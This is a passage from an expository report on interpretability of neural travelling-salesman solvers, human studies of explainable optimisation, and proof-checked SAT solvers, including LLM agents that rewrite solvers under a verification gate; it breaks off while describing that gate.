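Most of this work concerns three solvers. One is the Attention Model, or AM, the network that Kool and colleagues trained by reward. Its encoder runs once per map and computes a list of 128 numbers for each city. In an operation called attention, each of the encoder's three layers compares every city's list with all the others and adds to that list a weighted average of information from the others, with more weight on better matches.

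The decoder runs once for every city in the tour. It combines the average of all the lists with those of the first and most recent cities to get a list $q$. It then compares $q$ with a list $k_i$ for each unvisited city $i$, and turns the resulting scores $u_i$ into probabilities:

$$u_i = 10\tanh\left(\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{128}}\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}.$$

If three cities remain and have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

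*POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020) kept this kind of network but changed the training. A round tour has the same length whichever city it starts from, but in AM the first city strongly influences all later choices. POMO therefore builds many tours of each training map, each starting from a different city, and training reinforces the tours that are shorter than average.

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder*, moved most of the computation to the decoder. They suspected that computing the lists of numbers that represent the cities only once makes a network work less well on maps of sizes it didn't train on. Their solver, LEHD, recomputes the lists for the current city, the starting city and all unvisited cities at every step. This takes too much computation for training by reward, so the researchers trained LEHD by imitation, using pieces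 of random length cut from optimal tours. The network learned to reproduce these pieces in either direction.

| | AM | POMO | LEHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder layers, run once per map | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Decoder layers, run at every step | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Training | Reward | Reward, many starting cities | Imitation of optimal tours |
| Optimality gap on 100 evenly scattered cities | 4.35% | 0.85% | 0.57% |

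### Reading quantities with linear probes

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with the weights fitted to predict some quantity. If the probe is accurate on new maps, the activations contain that quantity in an easily readable form. In *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models* (2025), Zhang, Cao and colleagues first tried to predict the distance between the current city and a candidate for the next one.

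The researchers also collected decisions where the nearest city is the wrong choice, and fitted a probe to distinguish the link in the optimal tour from the link to the nearest city. To confirm that the shorter link was wrong, they checked that the best tour containing it was longer than the optimal tour.

The table shows results for maps of 20 cities. For distance, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is as good as always guessing the average. For links, the number is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct link above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the columns marked "with products", the probe also received the products of the two cities' numbers.

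| Activations | Distance | Distance, with products | Correct link | Correct link, with products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM, before the first layer | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| AM, end of encoder | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| POMO, end of encoder | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| LEHD, end of decoder | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The first row shows why probes need a baseline. A probe with products scores 0.71 on distance using only AM's initial activations, because the formula for distance contains products of coordinates. POMO's 0.79 is therefore weak evidence that the network computes distances. The results for links are more convincing, since predictions from the distance between the cities or from the initial activations were not much better than guessing. All three networks compute something about good tours beyond which city is nearest.

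However, a probe can find information that the network never uses. It also tests only for quantities that a researcher has thought of.

### Splitting activations with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to find candidate quantities that nobody thought to look for. It is a second, small network that takes the activations $x$ for one city and computes a longer list of numbers, $z = Wx + b$. It sets all but the largest few to zero and reconstructs $x$ from those few. Each number in $z$ is called a feature. Only a few features are active for any one city, so each often has a single recognisable meaning.

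In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers* (2025), Narad, Boussioux and Wagner trained a network like AM on maps of 100 evenly scattered cities. They fitted an autoencoder to data from 100,000 maps. It had four times as many features as activations, and a tenth of the features could be active at once. To interpret a feature, they overlaid ten maps and coloured each city by how active the feature was. Some features were active for cities on the outer boundary, some for cities in dense clusters, and some for cities on one side of a dividing line.

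The researchers assigned these labels by looking at pictures. When cities are scattered evenly across a square map, boundary cities nearly always lie close to its edge, so a "boundary" feature may respond only to coordinates. The researchers also chose the autoencoder's settings partly by how interpretable the features looked. They describe their analysis as primarily correlational and list tests that remain to be done, such as switching a feature off to see whether the network's choice of next city changes, and repeating the analysis with different random seeds.

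### Changing an activation and watching the decision

Researchers can test whether a network uses some information with a causal intervention, in which they change the activations that carry the information and see whether the output changes. Zhang and colleagues did a simple one on LEHD. They had already used probes to identify two of the 128 numbers in each city's final list, numbers 31 and 97.

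| Change to LEHD's final lists | Optimality gap, 100 cities |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57% |
| Keep only 31 and 97 | 0.65% |
| Keep only 21 and 123 | 183.80% |
| Set 31 and 97 to zero | 60.43% |
| Set only 31 to zero | 0.90% |
| Set only 97 to zero | 1.80% |
| Set 98 and 126 to zero | 0.62% |

LEHD depends on these two numbers, and either one can largely make up for the loss of the other. But the finding explains little about how LEHD chooses a city. The experiment shows where the result is held after the six decoder layers have computed it, just before the next operation adds up the 128 numbers, with fixed weights, to give each city a single score.

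Activation patching, a common intervention, replaces an activation with one from another input or another part of the same input. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a study of language models, repeats a warning by Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda that patching shows a causal contribution under a specific set-up and does not fully explain a model's algorithm.

### The three solvers on unfamiliar maps

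The most detailed study so far is *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, by Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026). They took published versions of AM, POMO and LEHD that had been trained on maps of 100 evenly scattered cities, and tested them on maps of up to 1,000 cities in seven kinds of layout. They also retrained the solvers on clustered maps of 100 cities. Each solver built one tour per map, always choosing the most probable next city. The table shows the average optimality gaps on maps of 500 cities.

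| Layout | AM | POMO | LEHD | POMO, retrained | LEHD, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered (tight groups) | 51.8% | 43.5% | 5.4% | 24.7% | 1.9% |
| Expansion (cities pushed away from a line) | 18.3% | 34.7% | 2.7% | 24.1% | 1.8% |
| Explosion (cities pushed away from a point) | 18.8% | 33.1% | 2.1% | 24.9% | 1.9% |
| Grid (some cities in rows and columns) | 21.1% | 26.9% | 1.8% | 22.2% | 1.3% |
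| Implosion (cities pulled towards a point) | 34.1% | 33.0% | 3.8% | 24.2% | 1.3% |
| Mixed (some scattered, some in groups) | 21.3% | 35.7% | 2.3% | 25.2% | 1.7% |
| Uniform (evenly scattered) | 21.0% | 34.0% | 1.6% | 24.6% | 1.4% |

POMO does very well on 100 evenly scattered cities, but on 500 its tours are 34 per cent too long. That is worse than the 25 to 27 per cent that Ba and colleagues measured for the nearest neighbour rule on their benchmark maps. POMO's training results don't reveal this weakness, just as the training results for the evolved packing rules didn't reveal that they would do badly on unfamiliar lists.

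### A sweep around the starting city

To find out what AM and POMO do, Askari and colleagues measured the shape of the tours these solvers produced. They drew a line from the starting city to the second city, then tracked how a second line, from the starting city to the current city, turned away from the first. On average, the second line turned clockwise in POMO's tours and anti-clockwise in AM's. It turned in no consistent direction in the other solvers' tours.

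The researchers also divided each map's cities into layers, with the outermost cities in the first layer, the outermost of the remaining cities in the second, and so on. They counted how often a tour left the outer layers, went at least halfway to the deepest one and came back out. Tours from AM and POMO did this far more often than tours from LEHD, especially on larger maps. So both AM and POMO sweep around the starting city while moving in and out.

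This pattern works well if the cities are evenly spread. On a clustered map, it can take the tour out of a cluster before visiting every city there, which makes a second long trip necessary. The results for 100 cities fit this explanation, and they separate the effect of clusters from that of size. Going from evenly scattered to clustered maps of 100 cities raised the gap from 4.35 to 41.4 per cent for AM, from 0.85 to 7.0 per cent for POMO and from 0.57 to 1.5 per cent for LEHD. At 500 cities, POMO's gap is already 34 per cent without clusters, so most of its gap on clustered maps of that size comes from the number of cities.

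Retraining POMO on clustered maps tested the explanation. Afterwards, POMO mostly moved in and out within one cluster before going on to the next, though it still swept in the same direction. Its gap fell on all seven layouts at both 500 and 1,000 cities. On clustered maps with 500 cities, it fell from 43.5 to 24.7 per cent. But the gap rose from 0.85 to 3.18 per cent on maps of 100 evenly scattered cities, the kind POMO had originally learned from.

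The training data therefore shape the pattern, but it is less clear that the new pattern caused the improvement. LEHD has no such sweep, yet the same kind of retraining cut its gap on clustered maps of 500 cities from 5.4 to 1.9 per cent. Clustered maps may simply be better training material for large problems.

A user can test for directional bias without examining the network's internals. Rotating a map does not change the length of any tour, so a solver should do equally well on the rotated version. Askari and colleagues tested each map at six angles and compared the best and worst gaps. On clustered maps of 500 cities, the two gaps differed on average by 2.9 percentage points for LEHD, 20.6 for POMO and 101.5 for AM. A user can also exploit this bias by running the solver on several rotated copies and keeping the shortest tour. Kwon and colleagues included this method in POMO, using eight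 rotated or mirrored copies and many starting cities, and reached a gap of 0.14 per cent on maps of 100 evenly scattered cities.

### Later moves in LEHD's activations

In LEHD, the current city's attention goes mostly to the cities the tour will visit in the next few steps. Askari and colleagues therefore fitted probes to predict which city LEHD would visit one to six steps later. A probe scores every unvisited city and is right if the city LEHD later visits scores highest. The table shows how often the probes were right using activations from the fifth decoder layer.

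| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cities, all decisions | 95.6% | 86.0% | 58.1% | 32.9% | 22.4% | 16.7% |
| 100 cities, next city is not the nearest | 83.4% | 68.4% | 39.4% | 30.1% | 19.7% | 15.2% |
| 500 cities, all decisions | 94.5% | 77.7% | 43.6% | 28.2% | 20.4% | 15.4% |
| 500 cities, next city is not the nearest | 78.2% | 56.2% | 30.3% | 22.5% | 17.4% | 13.7% |

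With 50 cities left, a random guess would be right 2 per cent of the time. For AM and POMO, accuracy dropped sharply after the first step.

These figures alone do not show that LEHD plans ahead. *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the good tours it analysed, the next city was the nearest unvisited one about 83 per cent of the time. Someone who knew LEHD's next city could therefore often guess the one after it from the map. The rows for decisions where the next city is not the nearest only partly rule out this explanation, because the step after that may still go to the nearest unvisited city.

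Askari and colleagues therefore intervened. At a given step, they noted LEHD's first choice $a$ and its second choice $a'$. They forced the solver to take $a'$, let it continue, and recorded the cities it visited two to five steps after the decision. Then they returned to the original step and changed only the activations of those later cities. If $r$ is a city's list of activations and $w$ holds the weights of the probe for that step, the new list is

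$$r' = r + \alpha\,\frac{w}{|w|^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w\cdot r' = w\cdot r + \alpha.$$

The change raises the probe's score for that city by exactly $\alpha$. The researchers measured how much this changed the difference between the scores of $a'$ and $a$. With $\alpha = 5$, the difference shifted in favour of $a'$, although they had not changed the activations of either city. Equally large changes in random directions, or changes to cities from other parts of the route, had little effect.

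Large changes can push a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. Here the change was about a quarter as large as the original activations, and the changed activations pointed in nearly the same direction as the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. With $\alpha = 10$, the change was half as large as the original activations.

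A second experiment changed the map instead of the activations. The researchers shortened the second-choice route by moving its later cities closer together. LEHD's scores shifted towards the second choice, while POMO's shifted much less. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that LEHD's next move depends on where the route could go afterwards. Moving the same cities further apart made no meaningful difference, which fits this conclusion less well, because a solver that compared the lengths of possible routes should then favour the second choice less.

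The starting city also affects LEHD's route, because the tour has to end there. Askari and colleagues replaced the starting city's activations with those of a city already visited, and compared the order of the remaining cities before and after. When the two cities were at most 30 degrees apart, as seen from the current city, the longest sequence common to both orders covered 77 per cent of the remaining cities. When they lay in nearly opposite directions, it covered 39 per cent, while the longest sequence common to the new order and the reverse of the old one covered 54 per cent. LEHD tends to visit distant cities first and work back towards the end point, so a false end point on the other side reverses the route. In POMO's tours, the sequence common to the old and new orders covered 96 per cent at every angle.

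Some of these findings carried over to vehicle routing, in which several routes start and end at a depot and each vehicle has a limited capacity. LEHD's activations again contained information about later moves, and steering those activations again changed its choices. But replacing the depot's activations did not reverse LEHD's routes. At most angles, the replacement disrupted POMO's routes at least as much as LEHD's. POMO still turned clockwise, and AM now turned slightly clockwise too. An account of how a solver works on one problem may therefore be wrong for a closely related one.

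### The convex-hull test

Askari and colleagues also used a test that requires no access to the network. If each city were a nail in a board, a rubber band stretched around all the nails would touch only the outermost ones. These outermost cities are the corners of the convex hull. On a flat map with straight-line distances, every optimal tour visits them in their order around the band, though it may visit other cities in between.

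To see why, suppose the corners A, B, C and D lie in this order around the band, but the tour visits them in the order A, C, B, D. The stretch from A to C divides the area inside the band in two, with B on one side and D on the other, so the stretch from B to D must cross it. Whenever two links cross, replacing them with two that do not cross gives a shorter tour, so the original was not the shortest. In the earlier example of four cities in a rectangle, the tours of 16 and 18 km both have crossing links.

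A failed test proves that a tour is not optimal, but it does not measure how much longer than optimal the tour is. On 500 evenly scattered cities, LEHD's tours were only 1.6 per cent too long on average, yet about 15 per cent of them failed. AM's tours were 21 per cent too long, and less than 1 per cent failed. AM's sweep keeps the outer cities in order but wastes distance in the interior. The number of crossings is more informative. LEHD's tours had 0.75 crossings on average, AM's had 4.75 and POMO's had 50. 2-opt can remove these crossings afterwards. Neither test works for road distances, where the best route may cross itself on the map.

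### A readable copy of the solver

Duan and colleagues built copies of solvers from short, readable programs. A language model writes and revises the programs, each of which scores the unvisited cities by some rule, such as favouring isolated cities that would require a long detour later. A small neural network sets each program's weight at each step. On problems with 100 cities, the copies picked the same next city as the solver POMO in 94.1 per cent of cases and the same as the solver LEHD in 94.7 per cent. For vehicle routing, the figure was about 86 per cent.

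The copy helped the researchers find and repair a fault. On maps of 100 cities in a narrow diagonal band, the original network's tours were 38.2 per cent longer than those of LKH, and the copy's were 24.2 per cent longer. The researchers could see the cause in the copy's programs, which all favoured nearby cities and left none for the way back, so the tour ended with one long trip without stops. They added distance penalties and three programs that keep the tour near one edge of the band on the way out and near the opposite edge on the return. This reduced the copy's gap to 7.0 per cent. Adding the same rule to the original network's scores reduced its gap only to 36.9 per cent.

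The copy describes POMO least reliably on large maps, though, which is where an auditor most needs an accurate description. On 500 cities, the copy's tours were 14.6 per cent shorter than POMO's. That makes it a better solver, but anyone who used it to predict POMO's behaviour there would have missed much of POMO's failure. The network that weights the programs also remains unexplained.

### What an auditor would still need

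These networks are small, with 128 numbers per city and at most seven layers, but the explanations are still partial. Knowing that POMO sweeps clockwise is not enough to predict the next city it will choose on a new map. It suggests that clustered maps will cause trouble, but not how much.

An explanation would count as audit evidence only if people could use it to make predictions that might turn out wrong. For example, before running POMO on several hundred unseen maps, an engineer could use the account of its sweep to rank them by how badly it will do. If this ranking is no better than one based only on the number of cities and how clustered they are, the account adds nothing to ordinary testing. The engineer would also need to repeat the experiments on the exact version in use and on several separately trained versions. Askari and colleagues used one published version of each solver for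 their main tests, and AM's change of direction between two problems suggests that details such as direction may be accidents of training.

It is also unclear which design choice made LEHD depend on later moves. LEHD differs from AM and POMO both in its heavy decoder and in learning from optimal tours, and the study did not vary the two separately, so copying only the decoder might not reproduce the behaviour.

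All these results are averages over sampled maps or effects at sampled decisions, so they do not show how long a solver's worst tour could be. A formal proof about the network could set an upper limit on that length, but current verification benchmarks include no route planners. Operators can still use the findings to send clustered maps to LEHD instead of POMO. They would also have to compare tour lengths with those of a classical solver, because other layouts can cause failures for other reasons, as the diagonal bands did.

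## Studies of people: which solutions they understand and which errors they catch

A driver following a route usually sees only the route and may want to know why it is a good one, which is a different question from how the solver found it. *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (2024) likewise distinguishes interpretable methods from after-the-fact explanations, which justify one solution and may reveal nothing about how the solver works.

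Catalano, Brownlee and colleagues (2024), in *Mining Potentially Explanatory Patterns via Partial Solutions*, explain solutions purely by what they contain. Their program compares many scored solutions to find patterns that go with high average scores, favouring short patterns with no unnecessary parts. If the solutions are rows of six zeros and ones, the pattern `111***` stands for every row that starts with three ones. In a staff rota, a pattern might assign a particular group of employees to a particular task. A planner could use such patterns to explain a plan from any solver, including a neural one. They tested the program on benchmark problems, not on people.

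### Which packing is easier to understand

Many instances have several optimal solutions, and Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Interpretability*, studied why some look much clearer than others. In their packing problem, the bins are fixed and the goal is to maximize the total size of the packed items. Suppose two bins hold 10 and 8 kg, and the items weigh 6, 5, 4, 2 and 1 kg. Two packings fill both bins completely. One puts 6 and 4 in the larger bin and 5, 2 and 1 in the smaller. The other puts 5, 4 and 1 in the larger bin and 6 and 2 in the smaller.

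The researchers' first measure is how far a packing is from the one a greedy rule produces. The rule starts with the largest bin and always adds the largest remaining item that fits. It produces the first packing, so that packing's distance is 0. The second packing puts three items in different bins than the greedy packing does. Moving them means removing three assignments and adding three, so the distance is 6.

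The second measure is the complexity of each bin's contents. It depends on the number of items $N$, their relative sizes $C$ and the unused share of the bin $E$:

$$L = -\left[\ln p(N) + \ln p(C \mid N) + \ln p(E \mid N)\right].$$

The probabilities come from a model of simple bins, so a bin with a high $L$ is unlikely under that model. A packing's score is the average $L$ of its bins.

The third measure, visual disorder, is 0 if the display lists bins and items in order of size. If it lists the items as 5, 6, 4, 2, 1, one of the ten pairs is in the wrong order. The rank correlation with a sorted list is then (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, so the disorder of the items is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The two bins are in order, so their disorder is 0. The average for the whole display, weighted by the number of items and bins, is (5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0)/7 ≈ 0.14.

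After an exploratory study with 73 participants, the researchers registered their hypotheses and ran a second study. They recruited people online in the US and the UK; 87 people completed the study, and 73 remained after exclusions. Each participant solved seven packing problems for practice and then, in each of 25 pairs, chose the packing they found easier to understand. The problems had 4 to 6 bins and 7 to 9 items, and both packings in every pair were optimal.

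The table shows how preferences changed when one packing was one standard deviation more complex than the other. An odds ratio of 0.73 means that the odds of choosing the more complex packing fell by 27 per cent.

| Measure | Odds ratio, exploratory study | Odds ratio, second study (95% interval) | Change in the chance of choosing it, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the greedy rule | 0.67 | 0.73 (0.64–0.83) | −7.6 points |
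| Complexity of bin contents | 0.86 | 0.79 (0.70–0.90) | −5.7 points |
| Visual disorder | 0.59 | 0.69 (0.62–0.77) | −8.8 points |
| Distance from a diagonal layout | 0.81 | 0.97 (0.86–1.09) | No reliable effect |

The last row is a control for the possibility that people simply like diagonal lines, which greedy packings often form in the display. In the second study, a preference for diagonals did not explain people's choices.

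The result for bin contents is harder to interpret than the other two. Between the studies, the researchers refitted the model behind this measure to the first group's choices, which reduced the amount each extra item added to a bin's score from 3.77 to 0.044. The new formula predicted the choices of new people, but it no longer amounts to "fewer items are simpler".

Together, the measures explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in choices. Carelessness probably does not account for most of the rest, since 64 of the 73 participants gave consistent answers when they compared three packings in pairs.

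The other evidence was weaker. The researchers expected people to choose faster when two packings differed more. In the exploratory study this held for all three measures, but in the second study it held only for distance from the greedy rule. There, choices were about 4 per cent faster per standard deviation. The researchers also expected people to look longer at the more complex packing, but webcam recordings showed no such effect in either study. Webcam tracking is imprecise and could have missed a small effect.

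A planning system could use these findings without making its answers worse, by sorting its display and choosing the most greedy-looking of several equally good answers. But every packing was optimal, so participants had no errors to catch. Pegler and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have chosen partly on neatness. A neat but wasteful packing might well seem clearer than an untidy optimal one.

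### Paying a little more for a familiar plan

Sometimes the clearest plan is not among the best ones, and a planner has to decide how much clarity is worth. Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Data-driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization*, count a solution as explainable if it resembles what people chose in similar situations before. A dispatcher can then justify today's route by pointing to earlier days. Their method minimises

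$$\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\sum_i w_i\, d(x, x_i),$$

where $f(x)$ is the cost of the solution $x$, $d(x,x_i)$ measures how much it differs from the past solution $x_i$, and $w_i$ is larger for more similar situations. The planner picks $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and a smaller $\alpha$ gives more weight to familiarity.

Suppose drivers took the ring road on two earlier mornings. The first morning had traffic just like today's, so it gets weight 1. The second was less similar, so it gets weight 0.5. If a route differs from the ring road by 12 km of road, its penalty is 12 × (1 + 0.5) = 18.

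| Route | Minutes | Km that differ | Penalty | Total, α = 0.95 | Total, α = 0.8 | Total, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the centre | 40 | 12 | 18 | **38.9** | 35.6 | 29.0 |
| Mostly ring road | 41 | 4 | 6 | 39.25 | **34.0** | 23.5 |
| Ring road | 44 | 0 | 0 | 41.8 | 35.2 | **22.0** |

With α = 0.8, the method accepts a route that takes one minute, or 2.5 per cent, longer than the fastest. With α = 0.5, it repeats the old route exactly, at a loss of 10 per cent.

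In tests with traffic data from Chicago, routes with the best possible familiarity score took less than 3 per cent longer than the fastest ones. On an artificial map of two districts joined by three bridges, routes scoring above 0.9 out of 1 took about 20 per cent longer. Aigner and colleagues did not test whether people understand familiar routes better. They warn that a badly chosen feature can explain anything. For example, all routes are alike in using some road out of the starting point. Copying the past can also be unfair if the same staff always get the unpopular shifts.

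The method depends on what counts as a similar situation. The follow-up *Feature Selection for Data-driven Explainable Optimization* (Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to pick a few features to compare, such as the traffic in certain districts. Finding the best selection is NP-complete, but a simple local search worked well. On a map of central Chicago, comparing a few selected features often led to shorter routes than comparing the traffic on every road. These tests also had no human participants.

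Other researchers explain a solution without changing it. Otto, Kurtz and Birbil (2025), in *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization*, explain a solver's decisions and the resulting objective value together, so that the explanations fit the structure of the problem. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) did include a user study, in which participants compared a short explanation of a meeting schedule with a longer one. The researchers took the results as support for searching for the shortest valid explanation.

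### Spotting the shortest tour by eye

People draw good tours by hand, so they might also be good at judging finished ones. Kyritsis, Gulliver and colleagues (2022) tested this online with 120 people in *Perceived optimality of competing solutions to the Euclidean travelling salesperson problem*. In each of 50 rounds, a participant saw four tours of the same map of 30 to 70 cities and clicked on the one that looked shortest. The tours came from four simple heuristics, including nearest neighbour and farthest insertion.

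Participants were right 47 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They tended to choose tours that enclosed a large area and had few crossings. A statistical model fitted to the enclosed area, the number of crossings and the variation in link lengths labelled 373 test tours as the shortest of their set. It was right about 358 of them and missed 35 other shortest tours. The pictures therefore contained enough information for much better choices, and a program that adds up the distances would be right every time.

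People's performance depends on the tours they are shown. Kyritsis and colleagues cite an earlier study with success rates of 66 per cent based on crossings and 91 per cent based on area, and suggest that their own participants may have struggled because none of the four tours was very good. *Heuristics for Comparing the Lengths of Completed E-TSP Tours* describes an experiment in which people rated ten-city tours that were up to 45 per cent longer than the optimum. The ratings rose steadily as the tours got closer to the optimum. People can apparently see large differences on small maps, but a learned solver's tours of large maps may be only a few per cent too long.

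Some tours from the neural solver LEHD cross themselves but are still close to optimal, so rejecting every tour with a crossing would discard good ones.

### Seeing inside a model and missing its mistakes

If people cannot judge an answer by eye, it might help to show them how the method works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 laypeople. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but both versions almost always made the same predictions.

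The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers therefore included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. A participant who noticed the odd layout could correct the price.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original prices | Smaller corrections |
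| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants first gave their own estimates | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-fact formula predicted the model's output best, so that version was the most interpretable by Kim and colleagues' definition. Yet seeing a formula made people worse at noticing the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment, and the effect of the warning fits this explanation.

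For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model gave better estimates than people with one. For ordinary apartments, the model improved people's estimates, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions exactly.

Understanding a model can still be useful. The researchers knew which apartments would fool the model because they could read its formula and had time to look for weaknesses, while participants had to judge one apartment after another. Auditors are in a position more like the researchers', but dispatchers are more like the participants, and a warning that today's map is unlike the training maps may help them more than a description of the network. However, predicting a price is much simpler than judging a route or a rota, so the effect might be different for those tasks.

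### A trial with people from the industry

Most of these participants had no experience of planning. Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation*, instead worked with 28 employees of Terranova, a company that makes software for utilities. Their tool helps people change a schedule when, for example, a technician calls in sick. It shows whether the new schedule is good and why.

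In one example, technician 1 has jobs 1 and 3, and technician 2 has only job 2. The cost, which combines working time and travel, is 88 for technician 1 and 43 for technician 2. Moving job 3 to technician 2 changes the costs to 65 and 73, so the higher cost falls from 88 to 73. Anyone can check this explanation by recalculating the costs, without knowing how the solver produced the original schedule. But if the tool finds no such move, the schedule may still not be optimal, because an improvement might require several changes at once.

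The employees solved problems faster and more accurately with the tool than with conventional manual methods. This result is better evidence than clarity ratings because it measures how well people performed. But the tool also found the faults, so the comparison does not show how much the explanations contributed.

Newer work still tends to rely on ratings. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (October 2026) describes a system that gives a language model a graph of the reasons behind a plan, which made the model's written explanations more complete and readable. The researchers plan a study in which students will rate how satisfying, useful and complete they find explanations of recommended degree plans, but a student could give top ratings to a fluent explanation of a bad plan.

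Pegler and colleagues propose asking people to find errors or adapt a plan to new requirements. For a learned solver, researchers could show experienced planners a mix of sound and faulty plans, vary how tidy the plans look, and count the faults the planners catch and the sound plans they reject. Since a program can already catch violations of the written constraints, the most informative faults would be ones that no checker covers, such as a delivery outside a school just as the children leave. If planners missed more of these faults in tidy plans, making plans look tidier would make the system less safe.

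## Competition records: SAT solvers whose every answer is checked

Engineers often turn safety questions into SAT problems. To check whether a redesigned circuit ever behaves differently from the old one, they write a formula that is true only for inputs on which the two circuits give different outputs. If a solver finds such an input, anyone can test both circuits on it. An answer of "unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists, and if that answer is wrong, a faulty chip could go into production. Nobody can check this answer by eye, because the formulas can have millions of parts. The organisers of the SAT Competition, which has run regularly since 2002, therefore require solvers in its main track to prove their "unsatisfiable" answers.

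Language-model agents now write or rewrite some of these solvers. The competition's records show how well people can do with code that nobody fully understands if they check every answer.

### How a SAT solver works

The bracketed parts of a SAT formula are called clauses. Most modern solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values this forces, and then guesses again. If a clause becomes false, the solver traces the conflict back to the values that caused it, adds a new clause that forbids that combination, and undoes one or more guesses. The new clause saves work by ruling out the same combination in the rest of the search.

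Here is a formula with four variables and six clauses:

1. (a or b or c)
2. (a or b or not c)
3. (not b or d)
4. (not b or not d)
5. (not a or c)
6. (not a or b or not c)

Suppose the solver first guesses that a is false, which forces no other values, and then that b is false. Clause 1 now forces c to be true, which makes clause 2 false. So a and b cannot both be false. The solver adds the clause (a or b) and undoes its guess about b.

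Because a is still false, the new clause forces b to be true. Clause 3 then forces d to be true, which makes clause 4 false. This conflict follows from b alone, so the solver adds the clause (not b) and withdraws its guess about a.

The variable b must be false even without any guesses, so the clause (a or b) forces a to be true. Clause 5 then forces c to be true, and these values make clause 6 false. The solver has no guess left to withdraw, so the formula has no solution.

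Real solvers add rules to this loop for choosing the next variable, restarting the search, deleting old clauses and simplifying the formula in advance. A solver can have tens of thousands of lines of C or C++ in hundreds of files, written for speed. Proving all that code correct is a huge task, and programmers would have to repair the proof after every change. Mathias Fleury and colleagues built a fully verified solver, IsaSAT, but it is slower than the best unverified ones.

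### A proof that a simple program can check

Proof logging avoids the need to verify the solver. The solver writes each new clause to a file as it goes, and a checker then confirms the clauses one by one. For each clause, the checker assumes the opposite and follows the forced values until some clause becomes false. It never has to guess. The file for the formula above has three lines:

| Line in the file | The checker assumes | Forced values | Clause that becomes false |
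|---|---|---|---|
| (a or b) | a false, b false | c true (clause 1) | 2 |
| (not b) | b true | d true (clause 3) | 4 |
| Contradiction | Nothing | b false (second line), a true (first line), c true (clause 5) | 6 |

Without clause 6, the formula would have a solution, with a and c true and b false. If a faulty solver still wrote the same three lines, the checker would accept the first two. On the third, it would arrive at these values, find no false clause and reject the proof.

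DRAT, a common format for such files, also records which clauses the solver has deleted. It allows some steps that do not follow from the formula but cannot turn a solvable formula into an unsolvable one.

The checker has to be correct too. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* lists several toolchains that entrants can choose from in 2026. They typically work in two stages. An ordinary program first fills in details that the solver left out, such as which earlier clauses each step needs. A small checker then checks the completed proof. Researchers have used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that this checker accepts only correct proofs. A bug in the first program can make the checker reject a correct answer but not accept a wrong one.

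For a "satisfiable" answer, the solver only has to print the values, which a program then tests.

### What counts as solved

*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the competition's rules. Solvers in the main track ran on a single processor core and had 5,000 seconds for each of 400 formulas. The checkers had up to 45,000 seconds, and if a checker ran out of time, the formula counted as unsolved. A solver was disqualified if it returned values that did not satisfy the formula, or if it reported "unsatisfiable" for a formula with a known solution.

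The ranking uses PAR-2, a score that adds up a solver's running times and counts twice the time limit for every unsolved formula, so lower is better. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, a solver that takes 1,000 seconds on one formula and fails on another scores 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000 seconds.

### SATLUTION: agents that rewrite whole solvers

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents SATLUTION, a system from the chip company NVIDIA in which language-model agents rewrite complete solvers. It began with five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 cycles, one Claude model planned changes and another made them. A cluster of 800 machines then ran the new version on that competition's 400 formulas, and the agents used the results to plan the next cycle.

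Every new version had to get through a two-stage gate before its speed counted:

1. The code had to compile and handle 115 very easy formulas without crashing or giving an obviously wrong answer.
2. The solver then ran on a larger set of past competition formulas with known answers. A program tested the values behind each "satisfiable" answer, and an external checker tested the DRAT proof behind each "unsatisfiable" one. A single failure sent the version back to the agents.

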